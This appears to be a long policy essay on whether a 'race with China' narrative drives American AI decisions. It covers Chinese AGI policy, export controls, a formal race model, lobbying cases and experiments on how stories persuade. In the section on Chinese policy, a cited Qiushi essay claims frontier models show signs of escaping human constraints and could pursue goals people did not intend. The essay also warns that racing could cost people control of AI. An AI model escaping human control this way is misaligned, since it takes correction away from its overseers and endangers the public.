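| China's government is racing for it | Biden's senior staff, as Axios described them. Aschenbrenner expected China to "wake up" to AGI. | Refusing to slow down for fear that China will get there first |

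The case for the 2022 chip rules doesn't depend on any of these claims if their purpose is to hold back China's armed forces. The case for exporting the American AI stack doesn't depend on AGI either. The case for deregulation depends only on the belief that Chinese companies will overtake American ones that have to follow more rules.

The claim about sudden arrival matters because it implies that a small lead can become a large one. To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose the ability of AI systems, on some scale, doubles every year and the United States is six months ahead. Its systems are then 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as China's. If AI begins to automate AI research and ability grows a hundredfold each year, the same six months makes them 100^0.5, or ten, times as capable. Someone who expects an explosion may therefore think a six-month lead decides the future, while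 those who expect gradual progress can regard it as a commercial advantage.

Even a tenfold lead might not produce lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that a superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, leaving the rival without a deterrent. But it also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to steal the technology before its owner can exploit it. Even weapons designed quickly still have to go through procurement and production.

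The story of a race with China depends on four claims, which are less likely to all be true than any one of them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance of AGI within ten years. She also sees a 70% chance that it arrives suddenly if it comes, a 70% chance that a sudden arrival leads to lasting dominance, and, if all of that is true, a 70% chance of a serious attempt by the Chinese state. The chance that all four are true is then about 24%.

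0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

She thinks every step is likely, but she should give the whole story only a 24% chance. In the experiments on interest rates, investors treated the likelier possibility as certain. If she does the same at each step, she will give the whole story a 100% chance. A 24% chance of permanent subordination would still justify a great deal of effort, but she would also have to weigh the dangers of racing, which she might ignore if she thought the race was certain.

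### Is the Chinese government racing for AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a US-China race for global dominance a fiction, because a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He thinks the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Much of the evidence on Chinese policy up to 2025 supports him.

China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Liu compares it to Internet+, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through the economy. The AI+ Initiative's priorities are growth and the problems of an ageing population. In People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed every industry without giving one country permanent control over the rest.

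Chinese spending follows the same pattern. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China investing more narrowly, in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid a bubble. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, finds that Chinese developers compete on things other than AGI, such as efficiency and adoption. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, says that China prefers practical applications with tangible returns to speculative breakthroughs towards AGI. He likens China's release of open-source models, which attract foreign developers and poorer countries, to Mao's tactic of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

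Liu also found no concerted government move to pool the country's computing power, which she considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI at scale. This is better evidence than the wording of plans, because a government can easily leave a word out of a document but could not easily hide taking chips from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Some of Liu's other comparisons are weaker. She points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But one start-up's fundraising is a poor measure of AI funding in China, where the largest technology companies can pay for AI research out of their own revenue.

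Whether China was pursuing AGI became less clear in 2026. Its five-year plan, published in March, says the country will explore ways to develop 通用人工智能, which can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". Liu reads this as cautious and uncommitted. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that the plan lists the phrase separately from general-purpose large models, so it can no longer be just another name for them. She also reports that Zheng Nanning, a professor who works towards AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi. Yet Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out.

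The leading theory in Silicon Valley is that AI will write better AI in a rapid loop of software improvement. The Chinese researchers Qian describes more often expect AGI to need robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take longer. Qian thinks that if Beijing did decide to race, it would not rush to build what American laboratories are building.

Qian warns that the wording of official documents can mislead in both directions. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said AI was generating 80% of its new code. Americans would call this the beginning of self-improving AI, but neither organisation used the term.

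Other Chinese companies have since become more open about their work on advanced AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The impression jacquesthibs has is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Chinese companies are also getting better results. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, the Chinese commentator 周 (2026) writes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing, and cites a ranking of 189 models that placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 fourth. An article in The Wire China, which had published Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument, said it was a mistake to infer from Beijing's economic focus that Chinese laboratories were not working at the frontier.

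This evidence shows that Chinese companies could get close to AGI without a state programme, as American ones have, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state is racing.

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on global AI governance by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

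The passage is a small part of a long essay in which 青原 also worries about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the exclusion of poorer countries. 青原 criticizes unnamed countries for imposing export controls and for treating everything in AI as a security matter. 青原 wants AI to remain under human control but also wants industry to have room to experiment, and doesn't call for a slowdown. The essay makes it hard to maintain that nobody near the top in China has thought about an intelligence explosion. But 青原 describes one as a danger to everybody and doesn't mention a prize for the country that causes it first.

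American policy has affected the evidence too. Kwan Yee Ng, of the consultancy Concordia AI, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If the chip controls are one reason why China isn't racing, its restraint can't prove that the controls were unnecessary. Beijing's aims also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending partly on how far ahead or behind it believes it is.

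### The case for staying ahead anyway

Many people who want the United States to keep its lead can accept nearly all of this. They think it would be dangerous for an authoritarian government to have the best AI, whether or not that government set out to build AGI. AI well short of AGI can still improve weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks officials are right to worry about military and economic advantage, and adds that the two countries are competing over the ethical character of a technology that will shape much of human life. Even Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, who thinks Washington has misunderstood the contest, says the competition and the risks are real.

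The Chinese government could also change its mind. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, was relieved in December 2025 that it didn't seem committed to AGI, but feared what it might do if it committed late and found it very hard to catch up. If a Chinese company builds something close to AGI, the state could take it over without ever having planned for AGI. Chip factories take years to build, so an American government that waits for proof that China is racing may act too late.

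Export controls fit this argument well because they limit what China can do, whatever its aims. There is some evidence that they work. At a debate at Johns Hopkins University, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. She also quoted him as saying that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power to get the same results. A larger American lead would also give developers more time to test their models before a rival could overtake them, so people who want to slow AI down can have as much reason to support the controls as people who want to win.

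The controls have drawbacks. Phenomenal World argues that they may well have pushed Chinese companies to innovate rather than holding them back. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that some American experts think the controls have made it harder to work with China on governance. The race story can also undercut a loose network of Chinese researchers and officials who want stronger safety rules. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

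Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so. They give three reasons not to provoke a race. America might lose. Fear of losing could lead one side to attack the other, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. And if both sides cut corners on safety, people could lose control of the AI, and it would then matter little which country had built it.

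That argument is stronger against an all-out race than against controls on chips. A government can restrict exports, test its own models thoroughly and negotiate with Beijing at the same time. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how AGI might affect the rivalry without taking a position on whether or when AGI will arrive, and policymakers could be equally cautious about the race story's other claims.

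Trump's reason in September for refusing to slow down is harder to defend, because if the United States really is far ahead, it could spend some months on safety and still be in front. If its lead is as small as Kimi K3's ranking suggests, pausing alone would be riskier, but the United States would also have more to gain from an agreement for both countries to pause.

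## Do the stories cause the decisions or justify them afterwards?

American officials used the story of a race with China to argue first for keeping chips from China and later for selling them to it. They may therefore choose a policy on other grounds and add the story afterwards. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that because even experts understand AI poorly, policymakers fall back on familiar tales such as Frankenstein, which then anchor the rules they write.

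Three rival explanations of these decisions do not rely on conviction narratives. People may be pursuing their own interests, responding to competitors who would race whatever the story, or reasoning from evidence in the ordinary way and presenting the result as a story.

### Interests and evidence

Financial interests could explain much of what technology companies ask of government, with warnings about China added to justify the requests. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the American military, warned about China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Transformer reports that, over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Two years later he told senators that restricting technology such as facial recognition would leave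 America behind its Chinese competitors. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in arguing for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of New America calls it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

An interest doesn't make a belief insincere, though. Someone may found a defence company because they fear the Chinese military, in which case the belief came before the interest.

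Evidence could also explain the decisions. Suppose an official reads China's 2017 plan for AI, watches American models improve, and learns that China depends on foreign suppliers for its best chips. She could decide on export controls by weighing these facts. She would still describe her reasoning to Congress as a sequence of causes and consequences, because that is how people explain things.

A story and a decision can also have a common cause. Some critics say that talk of extinction has inflated investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

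### A race that needs no story

The structural explanation is that rivals race because stopping would let the other side win. An article published by the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, so continuing to race is rational for each side.

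*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

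Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to that team. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. It keeps cutting until the gain equals the loss:

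(s × e) / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and with *e* and µ both at 1, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has an expected utility of 0.25, but each would have 0.5 if both chose complete safety. Keeping *s* at 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. A team that restored complete safety alone would win only one race in eight, and its expected utility would fall to 0.125.

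The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues argue that information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues nearly the reverse in a RAND collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because governments would be less likely to misjudge each other. The two arguments are compatible, since Kreps is worried about conflict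 between states and Armstrong and colleagues about accidents.

In the model, disaster can be more likely than not even though nobody is mistaken, excited or afraid. This seriously challenges the view that a story causes the race. But the model takes its most important inputs as given. It assumes that the first powerful AI will transform the world, which is one of the claims in the race narrative. It also assumes a value for *e*, and an official who believes that Chinese AGI would be as bad as extinction has in effect set *e* at 1. In the two-team case with no information, halving *e* removes the danger altogether. So does doubling µ, which makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

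The teams also never misjudge how hostile their rivals are, though governments can. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can really do. A government might attack because it fears that AI will soon let a rival destroy its nuclear weapons, even if no AI could. The structure of the contest can therefore explain why people with certain beliefs would race, but not where they got those beliefs. A shared narrative is one possible source.

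### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish a story that guided a decision from one that somebody attached to it later.

| Question | What "yes" suggests | Why "yes" is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Did the story come before the decision? | It could have influenced the decision. | People also prepare the ground for things they already plan to do. |
| Does the person tell it in private as well as in public? | The person probably believes it. | A private listener may control money or power that the speaker wants. |
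| Did acting on it cost the person something? | The person believed it enough to pay. | The cost may be the price of a larger gain. |
| Did the person change course when its premises failed? | The premises mattered. | The person may have changed course for another reason. |

When someone carries on after the premises of their story have failed, it is hard to tell why. They may have been motivated by money all along, but Conviction Narrative Theory (CNT) predicts the same behaviour from a sincere person who has stopped taking in bad news.

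The tests are also better at exposing insincerity than at confirming CNT. An official who weighed the evidence carefully and then explained her decision with a story could pass all four. To distinguish her from someone who had adopted one story as certain, we would need to know whether she responded to changes in the less likely future, which is what the interest-rate experiments tested.

### Altman's Manhattan Project

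From 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and told them OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which draws on a New Yorker investigation, reports that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

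The timing suggests that this story did not lead Altman to try to build AGI. OpenAI already existed, and its founders' emails show that the rival they feared was Google. Altman made the claim in private, but he wanted money from the people he told and gave up nothing by telling them, so the privacy is weak evidence that he believed it. OpenAI also kept invoking China for years after officials had failed to find the project.

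Of the cases here, this one best fits an explanation based on material interest. That reading rests on an anonymous official's judgement, however, and China did publish an ambitious national plan for AI that year. Altman may have heard an exaggerated account of the plan and believed it. The officials asked for his source and checked, rather than simply accepting a frightening story from a prominent man.

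A few days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman told him in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). The newspaper describes this as an appeal to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's plans for AI. Because he offered the story and the deal together, we can't tell which persuaded Trump.

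### The fight over California's safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to safeguard against catastrophic harm. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, the firm said SB 1047 would weaken America's global lead in technology.

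OpenAI (2024) also wrote to Wiener, arguing that a clear set of federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". China was a small part of its case, which put more weight on the federal government's expertise in biological and nuclear threats and on the risk that companies would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

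Opposing the bill had no obvious downside for either company, and defeating it would spare OpenAI and any large developers in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio some legal duties. Their interests are enough to explain their opposition. But OpenAI was also endorsing some federal AI bills at the time, and a company can sincerely prefer one national law to many state laws.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model would be used in risky settings. He also worried about holding back innovation, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not mention China, and he rejected an argument close to OpenAI's main point, that California had no role in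 regulating AI's implications for national security.

Lobbyists told the story of a race with China because they expected it to persuade people, but Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. He may also have had unstated reasons. Still, the veto suggests that how often lobbyists repeat a story is a poor measure of its influence.

### Aschenbrenner's fund

Shortly after publishing his essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

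Here the story came first, and the investments follow from it. He bought into the industries that would supply the computers and power stations he had called for. Because his investors will lose money and his reputation will suffer if he is wrong about the boom, the investments are better evidence that he believes the story than a speech would be.

The fund is evidence of only part of his story, though. It could do well if ordinary businesses want more computing power, even if China has no interest in AGI and nobody ever gains lasting dominance. The fund also doesn't rule out self-interest. Once he owned the shares, Aschenbrenner stood to gain whenever an official or another investor came to believe his essay. He may have believed the whole essay when he wrote it, but changing his mind now could lose him money.

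### One race, two chip policies

The US reversal on chip sales to China is the most revealing case. Under Trump, David Sacks argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, said America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls.

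If "we are in a race with China" can lead officials either to sell chips or to withhold them, that belief alone can't determine which they choose. The choice also depends on how they define winning. Biden's officials defined it as reaching AGI first, while Sacks defined it as a world that runs on American technology. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) defines success as using AI throughout the economy and earning the public's trust, and says China may already be years ahead. By that definition, chip sales matter less than how American factories and hospitals use AI.

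So the story has some content, but the policy it supports depends mostly on how it defines winning. Material interest may influence that definition. Nvidia's suits a company with chips to sell, while a ban suits AI developers that compete with Chinese ones. But somebody with no financial stake could also reach Sacks's policy by believing, as his colleague Sriram Krishnan did, that AGI is not close. The test of failed premises would help separate these motives. An official who favours selling chips because they believe AGI is distant should reconsider if it begins to look near, whereas one who favours it for Nvidia's sake will look for another reason to continue.

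The part of the story that both administrations shared may also have made some policies hard to propose. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, critics accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing limits regulation at home and reduces international efforts to statements of principle. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The quote shows how politicians use the story, but Cruz might have opposed strict rules even without it.

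### What experiments have found

We can't observe what the US government would have done over the past ten years without the story of an AI race. Researchers can test a story's effect by choosing at random who hears it and comparing the results, but most of these experiments have studied members of the public rather than the people who make such decisions.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an early survey experiment, told all its American respondents that experts saw an arms race beginning. Some then read a short article. A version urging the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China had little effect on their views. A version that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced support for more spending on military AI by 27%. Another version described the same risk but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all, and it had little effect. Because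 the comparison group had also read about an arms race, the experiment can't measure how hearing the basic race story changes people's views.

Many respondents also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Answers on military investment and on working with China were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

Hoes and Gilardi's (2025) *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports the largest experiments on AI extinction narratives. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies in 2024, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others about its present harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read none.

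The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance after correction for the number of tests. The researchers found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. People rated these harms as more likely than existential ones throughout. In one study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next study did not reproduce this.

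These are modest changes in opinion after a few minutes of reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these findings do not show how such narratives affect funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

Campaigners' tests suggest that concrete events persuade people more than predictions do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, worry people more than extinction does. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), liberals found warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between rounds of testing, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, became public. The researchers then replaced the warnings with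 a simple account of the incident, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". But the news itself may have changed people's minds, and the new message contained new evidence as well as a better story, so the result fits ordinary reasoning at least as well as CNT.

### Voters and officials

Even if stories strongly affected the public, that would tell us little about policy, because officials often haven't followed public opinion on AI. Most American voters want more regulation than Washington has given them. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, although the Trump administration had been discouraging states from doing so. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an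 April 2026 survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Regulation is also popular in China, which, along with Britain and the United States, had the highest support for it among the seven countries in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The race story appeals to some voters. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for America to lead the world in AI. Among all adults, 43% called it extremely or very important and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. People can want their country to lead in AI and also want it to regulate AI, so these surveys don't contradict each other. Officials and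 lobbyists have more often presented leadership and regulation as alternatives.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested stories on lawmakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent emails about AI to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly assigning each legislator one of six versions. Some versions told a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and a comparison group received only basic facts about the organisation behind the emails.

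In an experiment, legislators who received a story were 30% more engaged than the comparison group, as measured by whether they clicked on a link or signed up for or attended an online seminar. But expert information worked just as well as stories. For legislators of both parties, accounts of social harm were as effective as accounts of economic and geopolitical competition.

Clicking is a much smaller commitment than voting, and these legislators were not deciding whether to build AGI or restrict chips. No study has isolated the effect of a narrative on a decision by an AI company or a government. There have been few such decisions, and the people who made them had usually heard the same stories, stood to gain or lose from the outcome, and were watching the same rivals.

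## How does a story travel from a few authors to an industry and a government?

The people who decide about AI have mostly heard the same stories. Johnson and colleagues say that shared narratives spread through social networks. In *Narrative Economics* (2017), the economist Robert Shiller had earlier suggested a way to calculate how far such stories spread. He treats a popular story as an epidemic, using a model that epidemiologists have had since 1927.

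### Stories as epidemics

The model divides a population into people who have not yet taken up a story, people who are passing it on, and people who have lost interest. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each teller converts at the start, when almost everyone they meet is new to the story. If tellers talk about the story for ten weeks on average and each converts 0.12 people a week, R is 1.2.

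If R is below 1, the story dies out. If R is above 1, the story spreads until tellers keep meeting people who already know it, and then it fades, even though it is as catchy as before. The share of the population that eventually takes it up, z, solves this equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

If a share z of the population tells the story, and each teller makes R attempts that would convert a newcomer, the average person receives R × z attempts. If the attempts reach people at random, a person's chance of receiving none is exp(−R × z). Anyone who receives at least one takes up the story.

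| R | Share of the population that takes up the story |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Almost nobody |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

A story with an R of 1.5 is a quarter more contagious than one with an R of 1.2, but it reaches nearly twice as many people. A better title or a memorable scene could raise R by that much. Shiller's example is the Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue falling once tax rates pass a certain point. The economist Arthur Laffer is supposed to have drawn it on a restaurant napkin in 1974, at a dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. Few people noticed the curve until 1978, when Jude Wanniski, a journalist who had been at the table, published an account of the napkin. Newspaper mentions of it climbed until 1981 and then declined for many years. Laffer said he couldn't remember the dinner, and Wanniski offered no data showing that American tax rates were past the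 peak of the curve.

Many things that were briefly in the news would show the same epidemic-like rise and fall as the Laffer curve. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 promising tax cuts, so his campaign may have spread the story as much as it benefited from it. Shiller admits that no controlled experiment has shown that changing narratives cause booms or recessions. He also admits that the economy could be shaping the stories instead.

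Stories also differ from diseases in ways that matter for AI. People choose which stories to believe, and politicians and advertisers design stories to appeal to them. Someone who already thinks of AI as a normal technology will be harder to convert to the race narrative than someone with no opinion. People can also keep acting on a story long after they have stopped talking about it.

The biggest difference is that every listener counts equally in the model. In practice, a story that convinces five White House advisers could change export rules, even though one that convinces 100 million Americans may not. A few firms also seem to have most of the influence in the economy as a whole. *Granular Sentiments*, a study of how company managers talk about their business, finds that the average mood of around 50 firms can account for over half the variation in American business sentiment and output.

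### Optimism in company reports

Companies leave a written record of their stories, so researchers can check whether one company's outlook spreads to others. Flynn and Sastry (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, counted positive and negative words in about 101,000 annual reports filed by listed American companies between 1995 and 2018. They called a company optimistic if its balance of positive and negative words was above the sample median.

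Optimistic companies increased their workforces by 3.6 percentage points more in a year than pessimistic ones, and by 2.5 points more after Flynn and Sastry allowed for productivity, debt and recent share returns. Optimistic companies later had lower profitability and share returns, and their managers' sales forecasts were more likely to prove too high, which suggests the managers weren't simply anticipating good times. Flynn and Sastry also looked at companies whose chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired, since the resulting change of tone was unlikely to reflect news about the business. The effect on hiring was similar.

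Optimism also spread. When the share of optimistic companies rose by ten percentage points, any one company's chance of being optimistic the next year rose by about 2.9 points. A company that was already optimistic was 21 points more likely to be optimistic the next year. Adding the two effects (0.29 + 0.21 = 0.50) suggests that about half of a burst of optimism survives into each following year, unless economic growth renews it. General optimism therefore doesn't seem contagious enough to sustain itself. Flynn and Sastry could not rule out self-sustaining spread for many narrower stories, which could either die out or take over, depending on how many companies told them at the start.

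They estimate that swings in optimism explain 19% of the variation in American output, 32% of its fall in the early 2000s recession and 18% of its fall in 2007–2009. These figures are less certain than the effect on hiring because they depend on a model of the whole economy, and some of the model's values come from other research.

Excitement about AI was one of the narratives found in the filings. *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that companies pick up narratives from their direct competitors first, and that narratives starting at large companies have an especially large effect. Stories about new technologies are more volatile than the general mood and more likely to go viral.

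That sounds a lot like the data-centre boom, in which four large rivals raised their spending together. But the reports in the study end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The optimistic companies in the sample also later did worse than others, whereas Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses have been growing fast. The four rivals may be copying one another's story and also be right about demand.

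### What people remember a day later

Stories may also outlast other kinds of information because people remember them better. In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann describe how they tested this. They told 984 people about imaginary products and asked them to guess whether a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Each participant saw a statistic summarising many reviews for one product, a single review with some detail about the reviewer's experience for another, and nothing for a third.

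The statistic contained more evidence than the story and at first had slightly more influence, moving guesses by about 20 percentage points compared with 18 for the story. A day later the story had more influence, because its effect had fallen only to 12 points while the statistic's had fallen to 5.

The researchers think that unusual details make a story easier to find in memory. People remembered statistics better when they came with some context, and stories lost their advantage when participants had seen many similar ones. An official might therefore remember a single vivid account of an AI takeover for a long time, but might mix up the accounts after reading a dozen.

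A story can also influence people who know it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of four imaginary companies, adding a short supporting story for two of them. Every participant then learned that two of the verdicts, one with a story and one without, had been about other companies. For those two, participants should have returned to their starting estimates. The verdict without a story still moved their estimates by about one percentage point, and the verdict with a story moved them by 4.2 points. Neutral stories had no such extra effect. About a third of the extra effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

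A shift of 4.2 points is small, and participants had little reason to care about fictional companies. An official preparing a decision has notes, colleagues and more than a day. Still, these experiments suggest that a retraction or a revised forecast will not fully undo the effect of the original.

### Choosing the hopeful story

*A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) studies how an audience chooses between rival stories, which the epidemic model leaves out. In the paper's model, a story is a claim about what causes what, paired with a policy. The story relies on real correlations but may be wrong about the causes. The public adopts the story and policy that together offer the most hope, after subtracting the discomfort of departing from the policy it would otherwise prefer.

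In one of their examples, a country wants a hostile foreign regime to fall. The regime has a 50% chance of falling whatever the country does, and governments have taken a tough line about 59% of the time. Nationalism in the rival country is strong only when the line is tough and the regime survives, which happens about 29% of the time (0.59 × 0.5). It is weak the other 71% of the time.

- Doves say that toughness stirs up nationalism, which protects the regime. Every fall of the regime happened while nationalism was weak, so the regime fell in about 71% of those periods (0.5 ÷ 0.71). If a soft line keeps nationalism weak, it seems to offer a 71% chance of success.
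- Hawks say that nationalism comes and goes by itself, and that a tough line works when it is weak. Whenever nationalism was weak and the line was tough, the regime fell. Since nationalism is weak 71% of the time, a tough line also seems to offer a 71% chance.

Both stories overstate the true 50% by the same amount, so neither replaces the other. If hawks governed more often, the doves' figure would rise and the hawks' would fall, so the public would swing back towards the doves.

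The arguments over American chip exports have a similar structure. Both sides promise to protect the American lead, but they tell different stories about how. One side says restrictions will do it by reducing China's computing power, while the other says sales will do it by keeping China dependent on American technology.

The model applies less clearly to frightening stories. The race narrative can still be hopeful, because the politicians who tell it offer a way to win. A warning that people may lose control of AI is less comforting unless it comes with a plan that sounds likely to work. The model also suits voters better than presidents. Eliaz and Spiegler argue that people can indulge in hopeful fantasies about policy because they have so little influence over it, but a president has far more.

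Experiments support part of this theory. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) gave people small datasets and paid them for choosing actions that led to good outcomes. In some datasets, the action made no difference, but participants who read a misleading causal story about the data still changed their choices, mostly in the direction the theory predicted.

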